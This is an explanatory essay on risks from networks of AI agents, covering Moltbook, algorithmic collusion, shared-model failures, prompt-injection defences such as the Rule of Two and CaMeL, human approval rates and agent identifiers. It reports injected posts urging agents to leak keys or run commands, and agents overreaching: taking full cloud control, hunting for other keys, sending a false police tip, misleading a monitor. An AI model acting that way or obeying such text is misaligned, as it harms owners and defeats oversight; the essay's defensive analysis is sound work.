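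In August 2026, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1159, which would ban people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person had contacted an agency. Agencies would not have to treat messages from bots as if people had sent them, so the ten-day deadline for records requests would not apply. People could still use a chatbot to improve their own letters, provided they did not write far more often than an ordinary person would. This would protect an immigrant who uses a chatbot to correct her letter, but only if the agency can tell her letter from a bot's. CiviClick says it supports the bill and already complies with it.

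The simplest defence may be to judge letters by their arguments instead of counting them. Ten thousand copies of a good objection would then carry no more weight than one, though officials would have more to read. This would favour organisations that can hire lawyers and engineers over people who can say only that they dislike a proposal. Officials may also start to doubt real letters once they know that a machine could have written them. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, set out to study how such awareness affects political attitudes and behaviour.

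### What would show that a decision changed

The best evidence of whether the messages swayed a particular vote would be a record of what each member intended before they arrived. Draft recommendations, private tallies and members' own emails could show whether and when a member changed sides, and what they had just read. In Southern California, an investigator would look for members who supported the rules before the messages and opposed them afterward, then check whether the change came before or after the US attorney's warning. A member persuaded by 20,000 real constituents would not have been deceived, so the agency would also need to check with a proper random sample of the senders that the messages were really theirs.

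Even complete records can't show how a member would have voted without the emails. Researchers could better estimate the emails' effect if many local boards agreed to a trial. For a random half of their decisions, members would see every message and the totals for and against. For the other half, staff would first remove messages whose senders they could not confirm. If false messages matter, the two groups of decisions should differ, most of all where staff removed many messages. The trial would have to be large. If boards normally approve half of all proposals and unverified messages reduce that to 40%, researchers would need about 390 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

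Exhaustion is easier to measure, since agencies and software projects already record when a request arrives and when they answer it. If machine-written filings are overwhelming an office, its answers to confirmed residents should get slower as the volume rises, even when the number of residents writing stays the same. The curl project can compare the number of real flaws reported before and after it ended its bounty in January 2026 to see whether the change drove away good researchers along with the bad reports. Pressure on individuals leaves fewer records, but projects could ask reviewers in confidence whether an attack by an automated account had ever led them to accept something or stop reviewing.

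## Do many agents together produce outcomes nobody chose?

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had an operator who could have switched it off. If thousands of agents with different owners together cause harm, there may be nobody who can switch them all off, and perhaps none of the owners did anything wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how even two simple pricing programs, used by rival sellers on Amazon, reacted to each other in 2011 until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose one program always charged 1% less than its rival and the other always charged 25% more. Either rule could make sense alone, but together they would raise the price by about 24% a round, so a $50 book would pass $24 million after 62 rounds.

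### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify such failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | What the agents want | Conditions that produce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same thing | Incompatible habits, with no time or means to agree on one | Two cars block an ambulance because they make way in different directions |
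| Conflict | Different things, though all could gain by cooperating | Each gains by taking more, and none can trust the others to hold back | Assistants book a table at every restaurant in town and cancel most of them later |
| Collusion | Different things, where customers need them to compete | Agents adapt to one another and can all gain at someone else's expense | Petrol stations' pricing programs stop undercutting each other |

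To test miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian conventions. The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers built the conflict into the training, the test doesn't measure how often agents' conventions conflict in practice. The researchers expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate.

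More capable agents won't necessarily avoid conflict, because the conflict comes from their incentives. An assistant that books a table at every restaurant gives its owner a choice of dinners, but if everyone's assistant does this, the restaurants look full while many tables stay empty. In a benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested avoided exhausting the shared resource in only 54% of cases.

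Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that it raised profit margins by 9% where a station had competitors, and by 28% where there were exactly two stations. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the programs had learned to collude. The programs were not language models, but the case shows that software can raise prices for real customers without anyone telling it to collude.

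The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* announced this classification in February 2025 and stated that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged. A year later, researchers could watch tens of thousands of agents interact on Moltbook.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion based on crustaceans and written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

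Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts operated them, an average of 88 agents each. Owners could register as many agents as they liked with a simple program, so the total is a poor measure of how many were active. Li's two weeks of data include posts and comments from only 55,932 agents.

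Moltbook had also left its database unsecured, which exposed the agents' access keys, about 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Anyone with a key could post as the agent it belonged to, so a post from an agent's account might not have come from that agent. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset all the keys.

Li tried to separate autonomous agents from human-directed ones by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, whereas a person can tell it to post at any moment. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. An agent that waits 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts scores about 0.18, and one that waits 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 14 hours and 90 minutes scores about 1.45. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with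 at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

The estimated autonomous share is probably too low. Each time an agent wakes, it decides whether to post. If it posted at random one in every ten times it woke, with no human involved, it would score about 0.95 (√(1 − 0.1)), just short of Li's threshold for human influence. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three quarters of the times it woke. Timing can also make human-directed posts look autonomous, since an owner can dictate posts that the agent publishes on schedule.

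Li used the shutdown to check the method. Owners had to log their agents back in, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners, though an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the posts. Li also traced six of the phenomena that made Moltbook famous, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four apparently began with people, the site's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

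Owners mostly steered their agents indirectly, without dictating posts. They write a file that sets their agent's personality and beliefs. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) concludes from earlier work that this file shapes behaviour much more than other agents' reactions do. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users described choosing material, direction and limits and leaving individual posts to the agent.

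### What the agents passed on

*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts from the site's first 17 days. The model labelled 18.28% of them harmful, mostly as "manipulative", a category the researchers warn may be too broad. It labelled 3,378 posts (1.48%) malicious, a firmer figure because a security specialist reviewed posts in this category. Some were requests for agents to reveal their keys, install untrusted skills or run commands on their owners' computers. These posts often appeared in ordinary discussions about tools, where an agent looking for help might read them.

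A few people could account for many of the harmful posts. Two accounts, probably run by one operator, published 7,179 spam posts in a day, including about 5,000 in one minute. If the classifier labelled all of these posts harmful, they made up about 17% of the harmful total.

These figures measure what agents could have read, not whether they followed the instructions. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies enforcing norms. That is mildly reassuring, but the paper did not examine records of what the agents did next. An agent can warn others about an instruction and still follow it, or ignore it without replying.

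Agents also show little sign of having made one another more hostile to people. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) analysed about 1.08 million posts archived up to April and found that the negative share of agents' generalisations about humans stayed at around 40% to 46%. That is a lot of hostility, but the share should have risen if the agents had been radicalising one another.

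*Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued, seldom returned one another's attention, and largely ignored soft guidance, though strict rules changed their behaviour overnight. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents form a society with purposes of its own when left to interact. It is also weak evidence about how agents with work to do behave, since many of those on Moltbook had no real goal or lasting memory. By contrast, the agents that shared a message board during the Hugging Face breach had a task, and hundreds of them joined one attack. Moltbook does show that one operator can reach thousands of agents in minutes, and that owners will give agents access to their computers while also connecting them to a forum full of instructions from strangers.

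### Experiments on copying

Controlled experiments make it easier to see how much agents influence one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups of agents choosing between two opinions in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, using several models and group sizes. As their title indicates, agents that follow the majority can coordinate in larger groups than people can. This is useful when agents only need to agree, as drivers do about which side of the road to use. But when neither option starts with an advantage, a small early lead may decide which one wins, so the group can settle on an option that none of the agents' owners would have picked.

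A study published in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026 examined what happens when agents join a network of people. Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026) reports that Feng, Hitz and colleagues gave five language models the same kinds of choices that people had faced in two earlier experiments. In one, 277 people judged energy policies, and in the other, 284 decided whether to switch to a new messaging app. The choices included information about what others had done, such as how many friends already used the app. In general, the models followed others after seeing fewer examples than people needed.

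The researchers then used these results to simulate how a behaviour spreads through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, in 155,520 variations. Adding more agents made the behaviour spread further, and even a fairly small share of agents had a noticeable effect.

An invented group of ten friends shows how one agent could matter so much. One friend switches to a new app without encouragement. The others will switch once 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9 members of the group have done so. Nobody follows, because only one person has switched. If an agent that needs just one example replaces one of the two most reluctant friends, it switches, then the friend waiting for two does, then the friend waiting for three, and so on until all ten members have switched. I chose these numbers to make the group as sensitive as possible, and making one friend in the middle more reluctant would stop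 the spread.

The simulation has two limits. The models answered structured questions and never joined a real social network. Also, if the totals include the agents themselves, some of the increase comes from agents adopting the behaviour, not from their effect on people.

Agents can also pass on mistakes. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles several times in different styles, then tested how many of ten factual questions about each article it could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though each rewrite lost only roughly 6% of the remaining accuracy. Newer models would probably lose less, and an agent that checked the original article could avoid most of the errors.

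### One model, one mistake

Agents that run on the same model can fail together without copying or contacting one another. Few companies can afford to develop a leading model, and their training data overlap heavily. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents built on these models will share weaknesses and biases, though they don't measure how often such agents fail together. *Form Without Function* offers some indirect evidence. When Moltbook's instructions changed, the agents' posting rate changed, but their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same. The study attributes this consistency to the underlying models.

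Suppose 10,000 volunteers use agents to book halls, and each agent has a 1% chance of booking the wrong date on any given day. If the errors are independent, about 100 agents get it wrong each day, and the number rarely goes above 130. Now suppose all the agents use one model, and the errors happen only when a popular booking site changes its date format to one the model misreads. On 99 days out of 100 there are no errors, and on the other day all 10,000 agents book the wrong date. If the halls' staff can correct 500 bookings a day, they can easily handle the independent errors but not the shared ones.

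| | Independent errors | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors on an ordinary day | About 100 | About 50 | 0 |
| Errors on a very bad day | About 130 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Days per year with more than 500 errors | 0 | About 2 | About 4 |

Testing one agent at a time would not reveal the difference, because each has the same 1% error rate in all three cases. Shared errors also make it less useful to have one agent check another. If two agents each miss 1% of problems independently, together they miss one problem in 10,000. If they are copies that miss the same problems, the second catches nothing that the first missed.

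Sharing a model has advantages too. Ten thousand identical errors are easy to notice, and the developer can correct them all with one update. Agents may also find it easier to predict and cooperate with their own copies, although that would also help them collude. How well copies cooperate depends a lot on the model. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups using Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout, groups using GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and groups using Gemini were often below 60%. An owner who picks a model for its low price probably doesn't consider how many copies of it would behave together.

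### Imitation with real effects

A sceptic can explain most of this evidence without supposing that agents form groups in any interesting sense. Language models have learned from millions of human forum posts, so agents on a forum write what people on forums write. The programmer Simon Willison thought Moltbook's agents were playing out science fiction from their training data. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell argue in *Too human to model* that agents based on language models can be too expressive, detailed and hard to analyse for the simplified models that researchers need when they simulate societies. If a simulated town of such agents panics, it is hard to tell whether the panic came from the network, the wording of the instructions or a story in the training data.

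This is a convincing answer to claims that Moltbook's agents had developed a will of their own, but a less convincing one to the argument from competition, which doesn't require agents to have a will. An agent with access to a bank account moves the money even if it is only imitating a panicking customer. It also doesn't help much that people steer the agents. The owners of the German petrol stations chose to install the software, and each could have removed it, but drivers still paid more. A supply chain run by agents would have the same problem if each company could switch off only its own agents.

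But the petrol case is the only one here with measured harm to the public, and it involved ordinary pricing software. Most of the experiments with language models used old models in artificial settings. They show that group failures are possible, but give little idea of how common or severe they will be.

### Evidence from model updates

Companies that supply language models update and retire them on known dates, which gives researchers a natural experiment. Every agent that uses the old model changes on the same day, while agents on other companies' models do not. Researchers could compare how prices, cancelled bookings or payment errors change in markets where many agents use that model and in markets where few do. If each agent affects the outcome independently, doubling the share of agents on that model should roughly double the change. A much larger increase would suggest that the agents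 were reacting to one another. If agents are colluding, profit margins should rise most where every competitor uses an agent, and fall when one competitor replaces its agent with a human.

Providers could look for shared errors in records they already have. In the hall-booking example, if errors were independent, the daily number of errors would vary by about 10 around an average of 100. If the actual number were usually near zero and occasionally in the thousands, the agents would be failing together, even if their average error rate looked acceptable.

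It would also help to know whether agents act on what they read from other agents. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, a study of the all-agent platform Chirper.ai, matches the toxic posts that agents encountered with the comments they wrote in response. Those data can't show what an agent did outside the platform, but OpenClaw keeps a record of each session on the owner's side. If a few thousand owners shared those records, researchers could count how many agents read a malicious post on Moltbook and how many then installed the skill or ran the command the post promoted.

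## Do limits placed on the agent itself hold?

Agents sometimes overstep, and better training has made this rarer but hasn't stopped it. Developers and owners can add limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. A bank can refuse a payment, and a runtime can block a tool call, whatever the model outputs. But each limit also removes some of the leverage that made the agent useful.

### Fewer and smaller permissions

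The volunteer who runs the repair café could replace her £500 card with a prepaid one that holds £60. Her agent could then lose no more than £60, whether it misread a price, obeyed a fraudster or pursued an aim of its own. But it also couldn't book a £70 hall when every cheaper one was full.

An agent's access can also expire. A thief who finds a one-hour login a week later can't use it, and an agent its owner has forgotten about loses access automatically. However, if the login expires overnight, the agent stops working until the owner wakes up and renews it. Separate accounts for reading and acting keep an agent from changing things it only needs to read. For example, an agent that checks a hall's calendar through a read-only account can't cancel a choir practice to free up a Saturday. The owner then has more accounts to manage, and some services offer only one kind of login.

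OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. Agents also tend to take more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it. In another case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent whose login failed began searching files and settings for other keys.

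A narrow permission therefore does little good if a broader key is stored on the same computer. It helps to run the agent on a separate machine that holds only what the task needs, so that it has no other keys to find. Dividing the work between agents helps too. Eli Smadja of the security company Check Point said in *AI agents open door to new hacking threats*, an AFP report carried by Legit.ng, that people often make the "huge mistake" of giving one agent the power to do everything. Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Jin and colleagues list combining a browser with a file tool among the ways to attack OpenClaw, since the file tool can read a private document and the browser can send it out.

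### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that together let a stranger steal data from an agent's owner: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The theft requires all three. The stranger puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them because models can't reliably tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's. Blocking every way to send data out is hard, because even loading an image from a website can pass information to whoever runs the site.

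Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do at most two of the following within one session:

- process untrustworthy text
- reach private data or sensitive systems
- change something or communicate with the outside world.

If an agent needs all three, a person or an equally reliable check should approve its actions. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because it counts any change the agent can make, so it also covers an agent that a stranger tricks into making a payment or deleting a file.

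Suppose the volunteer's agent has an email account, a social media account, a cloud account and a payment card:

| Connection | Strangers' text | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social media account | Yes, in replies | Yes, in private messages | Yes |
| Cloud account | Sometimes, in uploaded files | Yes | Yes |
| Payment card | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

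Email access alone is enough to break the rule. If the same agent also has the card, anyone who knows its email address can try to get at the money.

The volunteer could comply by running three agents. The first reads her email and writes summaries for her, but can't send messages or make payments. The second reads public replies and publishes posts from the café's account, but has no access to her email, private messages or card. The third pays halls on a list she has written and takes instructions only from her.

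This arrangement would prevent the most impressive thing the original agent did, which was to change halls overnight because of a stranger's question about step-free access. Under the Rule of Two, such a question can't lead to a payment without a person's approval, so the volunteer would have to approve the deposit at breakfast. She might occasionally lose a hall because of the delay. That would be a minor problem for her, but a major one for a business that handles a thousand such requests a night.

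The rule also leaves some dangers. A stranger could still trick the publicity agent into posting something defamatory in the café's name. Meta says the rule does not sufficiently protect against spam, excessive privileges or agents' own mistakes. Long-term memory is another gap, because the rule applies to a single session and OpenClaw's memory files carry over to the next. MacCleery (2026), in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, reports that some attacks on Moltbook planted instructions in agents' memories to take effect later. The volunteer's three agents would therefore need separate memories, and she could undo that separation herself by pasting the reader's summaries into the payer's instructions.

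### Why a small failure rate is not small

Developers also train models to ignore strangers' instructions, and they scan incoming text for attacks. These defences barely reduce a model's usefulness, but they lower the chance that an attack succeeds without eliminating it, and an attacker needs only one success. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

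| Chance per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

This is why Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. Most web pages contain no attack, so a private agent might encounter very few attacks in a year. But an agent with a public email address could receive 100 in an afternoon, because sending them costs almost nothing.

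Models have become much harder to fool. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 attacks ten times each on several models. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or theft of sensitive data.

| Models | Successful attacks with automated review | Successful attacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
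| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

A result of 0 in 720 is impressive, but even if the attempts were independent, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attacks would be about one in three. Repeating the same 72 attacks also provides less evidence than trying 720 different ones. The testers had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could refine them against the target model. The comparison between companies may already be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of its automated review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

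In July, Anthropic's Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Less than a year earlier, Meta had called prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models. The July test supports Wu's claim for attacks that people have already thought of, but it can't show how the models would do against a patient attacker with a new one.

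### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Another approach accepts that a model may believe what a stranger writes, and stops the stranger's text from choosing the agent's actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
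2. When the program needs a fact from a stranger's text, a second model reads the text and returns a value, such as a date or price. This model has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before every tool call, this software checks those records against a set of rules and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the volunteer asks her agent to pay the deposit requested in a hall's email, and a fraudster sends a fake email in the hall's name. If the fake email contains an instruction to forward her inbox, the agent won't do it, because its plan has no step for forwarding mail. If the email instead contains the fraudster's bank details, the agent could follow the correct plan with the wrong account number. The records show that the number came from an email, so a rule allowing payments only to accounts the volunteer entered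 herself would stop the payment.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced usefulness comparatively little and was much more secure than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the owner's request after it.

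The drawbacks depend on the job, however. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the owner can foresee, such as paying a bill. It suits the question about step-free access less well, because the planning model would have had to plan for a stranger's question that might require a change of hall. Somebody also has to write rules that are loose enough to let the agent pay a hall it has just found but strict enough to stop it paying a fraudster.

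CaMeL doesn't stop a stranger from lying in an email, so a false promise of a ramp could still send forty people to the wrong building. It also doesn't stop the planning model from overstepping on its own. Willison adds that defences developers build into an application don't protect people who assemble their own agents from separate tools, as OpenClaw's owners do.

### Asking a person first

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions can catch both a stranger's attempt to trick the agent and the agent's own mistakes, provided the person notices something is wrong. Approval is most useful when an action is hard to undo or affects outsiders, and when the person has enough information to judge it. Some security specialists suggest requiring approval before an agent exports data or uses a bank account, according to Legit.ng.

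Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how often people let agents act without asking. People new to Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.)

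Anthropic thinks that experienced users now watch Claude and step in when necessary, instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but the company accepts that these users may also be giving Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. Watching works well for software, which a programmer can test before using it, but less well for payments, which may go through before anyone steps in.

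The study also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. Claude itself classified the actions and judged only 0.8% irreversible. At that rate, if an agent took 500 actions a day and its owner approved only the irreversible ones, she would have to check about four a day. The share would probably be higher for the volunteer, because her agent mostly sends messages and makes bookings, while nearly half of the actions in the study were software engineering.

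Asking people to approve every action makes them pay less attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of the requests they saw with a clearly dangerous command.

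The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

People might be more careful with their own files than the testers were with someone else's project. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers accept fewer interruptions. But the testers became less vigilant over a session, which is a good reason not to rely on frequent approval requests. The volunteer would do better to approve one plan that names the hall, the date and the price than to approve each of its ten steps.

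Automated review also makes mistakes. Resilient Cyber reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions by Claude and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. In tests with invented attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, improvements cut the share that the classifier missed from 12% to 7%. An automated reviewer can also make the same mistake as the agent it checks, as Anthropic's monitoring system did when Mythos 5's reasoning misled it.

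Evidence from real use is encouraging but indirect. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their type of review, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, though Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

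### Limits that need little attention

A spending limit enforced by the bank still holds when a tired owner approves a bad payment. The most an agent can lose is the limit for each period multiplied by the number of periods before somebody notices. If the café's card refilled to £60 every day and the volunteer checked it once a week, the agent could lose £420. Refilling the card by hand would limit the loss to £60.

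Rate limits work in a similar way. An agent limited to 20 messages an hour can send 160 while its owner sleeps for eight hours, enough to annoy a neighbourhood but too few to overwhelm a regulator. A rate limit does not prevent a single harmful message, such as the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. It also hinders the agent on the rare occasions when it has a good reason to message everybody at once.

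Owners can often make an action reversible. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, a file tool can move documents to a bin instead of deleting them, and the volunteer can tell her agent to use only halls with free cancellation. The drawback is usually a short delay or a smaller choice of halls. But whether someone can undo an action may depend on where it takes effect. An owner can easily remove code that an agent copied to the wrong private folder, but if the agent published the code, other people may already have downloaded it.

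Logs don't prevent mistakes by themselves, but somebody who reads them can catch mistakes sooner. A list of thousands of tool calls is of little use to most owners. MacCleery argues that agents should have to keep plain-language records that their owners can understand. An agent should not be able to edit its own log, because it could then hide its errors or misconduct.

A stop button that only ends the conversation may not stop the agent, because OpenClaw's timer can start it again half an hour later. The owner also has to cancel scheduled jobs and revoke its logins. Stopping an agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already made, and it comes too late if the harm takes seconds and the owner checks on it once a day.

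### What developers disclose

Most buyers can't find out which of these limits a product has. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases.

| What the public information documents | Agents (out of 30) |
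|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of its actions | 10 |
| An isolated environment | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 |

The researchers didn't test the products, so a missing entry may mean that a developer has a safeguard but hasn't described it. They asked every developer for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight kinds of information, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had only one each.

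Four agents that ran on their own had no documented stop function. Some business products let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones, which would discourage customers from doing so over a minor problem. Some browser agents asked for approval before logging in or paying, but Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet gave users little chance to intervene once it had started. Owners have the most reason to want control over browser agents, because these agents read a lot of text written by strangers.

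The index describes products as they were before 2026, and some have since changed. But it shows that customers at the time had very little information for comparing how well different agents' limits hold.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli (2025), who worked at Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that some agents should not exist. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, chooses tools and their inputs, and decides when to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, so people no longer decide what the program is able to do.

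"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" examines values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concludes that the risks to people grow as they give up control. An agent that can write any code might create a process that bypasses the limits its developers set. The paper finds no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and favours semi-autonomous agents that people can reliably override. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

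The paper's argument depends heavily on what counts as fully autonomous. The paper defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels lists only writing and running new code. Claude Code would meet the table's description whenever it wrote and ran a program, but it wouldn't meet the stricter definition if it was working on an isolated machine with narrow permissions it couldn't change. The stricter definition is easier to defend, and it would allow most of the agents people find useful.

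Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a system as capable as a person in every field should remain under some human control. They are replying to some supporters of full autonomy, who have argued that fully autonomous systems could help explain human intelligence, make up for human error, or help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. The reply is strong if human control has few drawbacks, but weaker if waiting for people would delay something as valuable as a cure.

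Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, including Lazar, make a case for delegation in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), though they don't answer Mitchell and colleagues directly. They argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. For example, an agent could dispute an unfair charge when its owner would never have time to. These benefits come from agents that act for a particular person and within that person's rights, so both groups could support such an agent, but they would disagree about one whose owner had stopped supervising it.

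A harder objection is that a system can look semi-autonomous because a person approves each step, even though that person has stopped reading the requests. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, but its view is supported by the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands. Someone approving her fiftieth request of the day usually lacks the independent instruments and strong reason to check that people had in the 1980 false alarm.

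Mitchell and colleagues could reply that this is a reason to build better controls rather than give them up, and they recommend technical limits as well as human judgment. However, an agent's owner can remove its limits. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. Keeping agents semi-autonomous would therefore require someone other than their owners to insist on it.

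## Can platforms, cloud providers, payment firms and the law hold such systems to account?

An owner can remove the limits on her own agent, but the agent still posts on someone else's website, often runs on someone else's computers and pays through someone else's network. The companies behind these services can refuse to serve the agent even if its owner objects, and courts can act against the owner or the developer. It helps to compare these checks by whether each would have prevented the known cases, shortened them, or only revealed who was responsible.

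### Agent identifiers and platform rules

A website often can't tell whether a visitor is a person or an agent. An agent identifier is a record attached to an agent's actions that shows it is an agent and who is responsible for it. The simplest identifier is a name. Website owners publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that named automated visitors may fetch. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Amazon's file listed 99 named agents as not allowed anywhere on the site in September 2026. But visitors can ignore the file, and it can't single out an agent that gives no name. Muse, an agent Meta launched that month, gave none. Meta said Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".

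Names are also easy to fake. A stronger identifier could use digital signatures. For the repair café volunteer's agent, it might work like this:

1. The volunteer registers with a company that checks her identity and gives her agent a secret key.
2. The agent signs every request it sends with that key.
3. A hall's website checks the signature and learns that the agent is registered and its key is still valid. It doesn't need to learn her name.
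4. If the agent floods the hall with bookings, the hall blocks the key and complains to the company, which can contact her or, if a court orders it, name her.

Researchers have also proposed shared systems that would build on such identifiers, including separate entrances for agents on busy websites, a common place to report incidents, and ways to reverse an agent's transactions.

If Claude's false murder tip had carried an identifier, the Philadelphia police could have rejected it automatically, or called Anthropic the same day instead of hearing from the company almost twelve weeks later. An identifier would not have helped Hugging Face, because an agent breaking into a server has no reason to show one. The people running Instagram accounts for fake American activists would not have labelled them either. Identifiers mostly help with agents whose owners and developers are willing to use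 them.

Websites can discourage even those owners from identifying their agents. If a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself and treats all other visitors as people, honest developers lose customers to developers whose agents don't identify themselves. Identifiers are more likely to spread if labelled agents get something in return, such as access that unlabelled agents can't have.

Many platforms forbid automation. Pattison and colleagues list Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times among the companies whose terms restrict it, and X's head of product has threatened to ban anyone experimenting with OpenClaw-style access. Platforms used to detect automated programs by their inhuman speed or mouse movements, but newer agents can avoid these signs. Bans therefore mainly affect people who admit to using an agent or whose agent is easy to detect.

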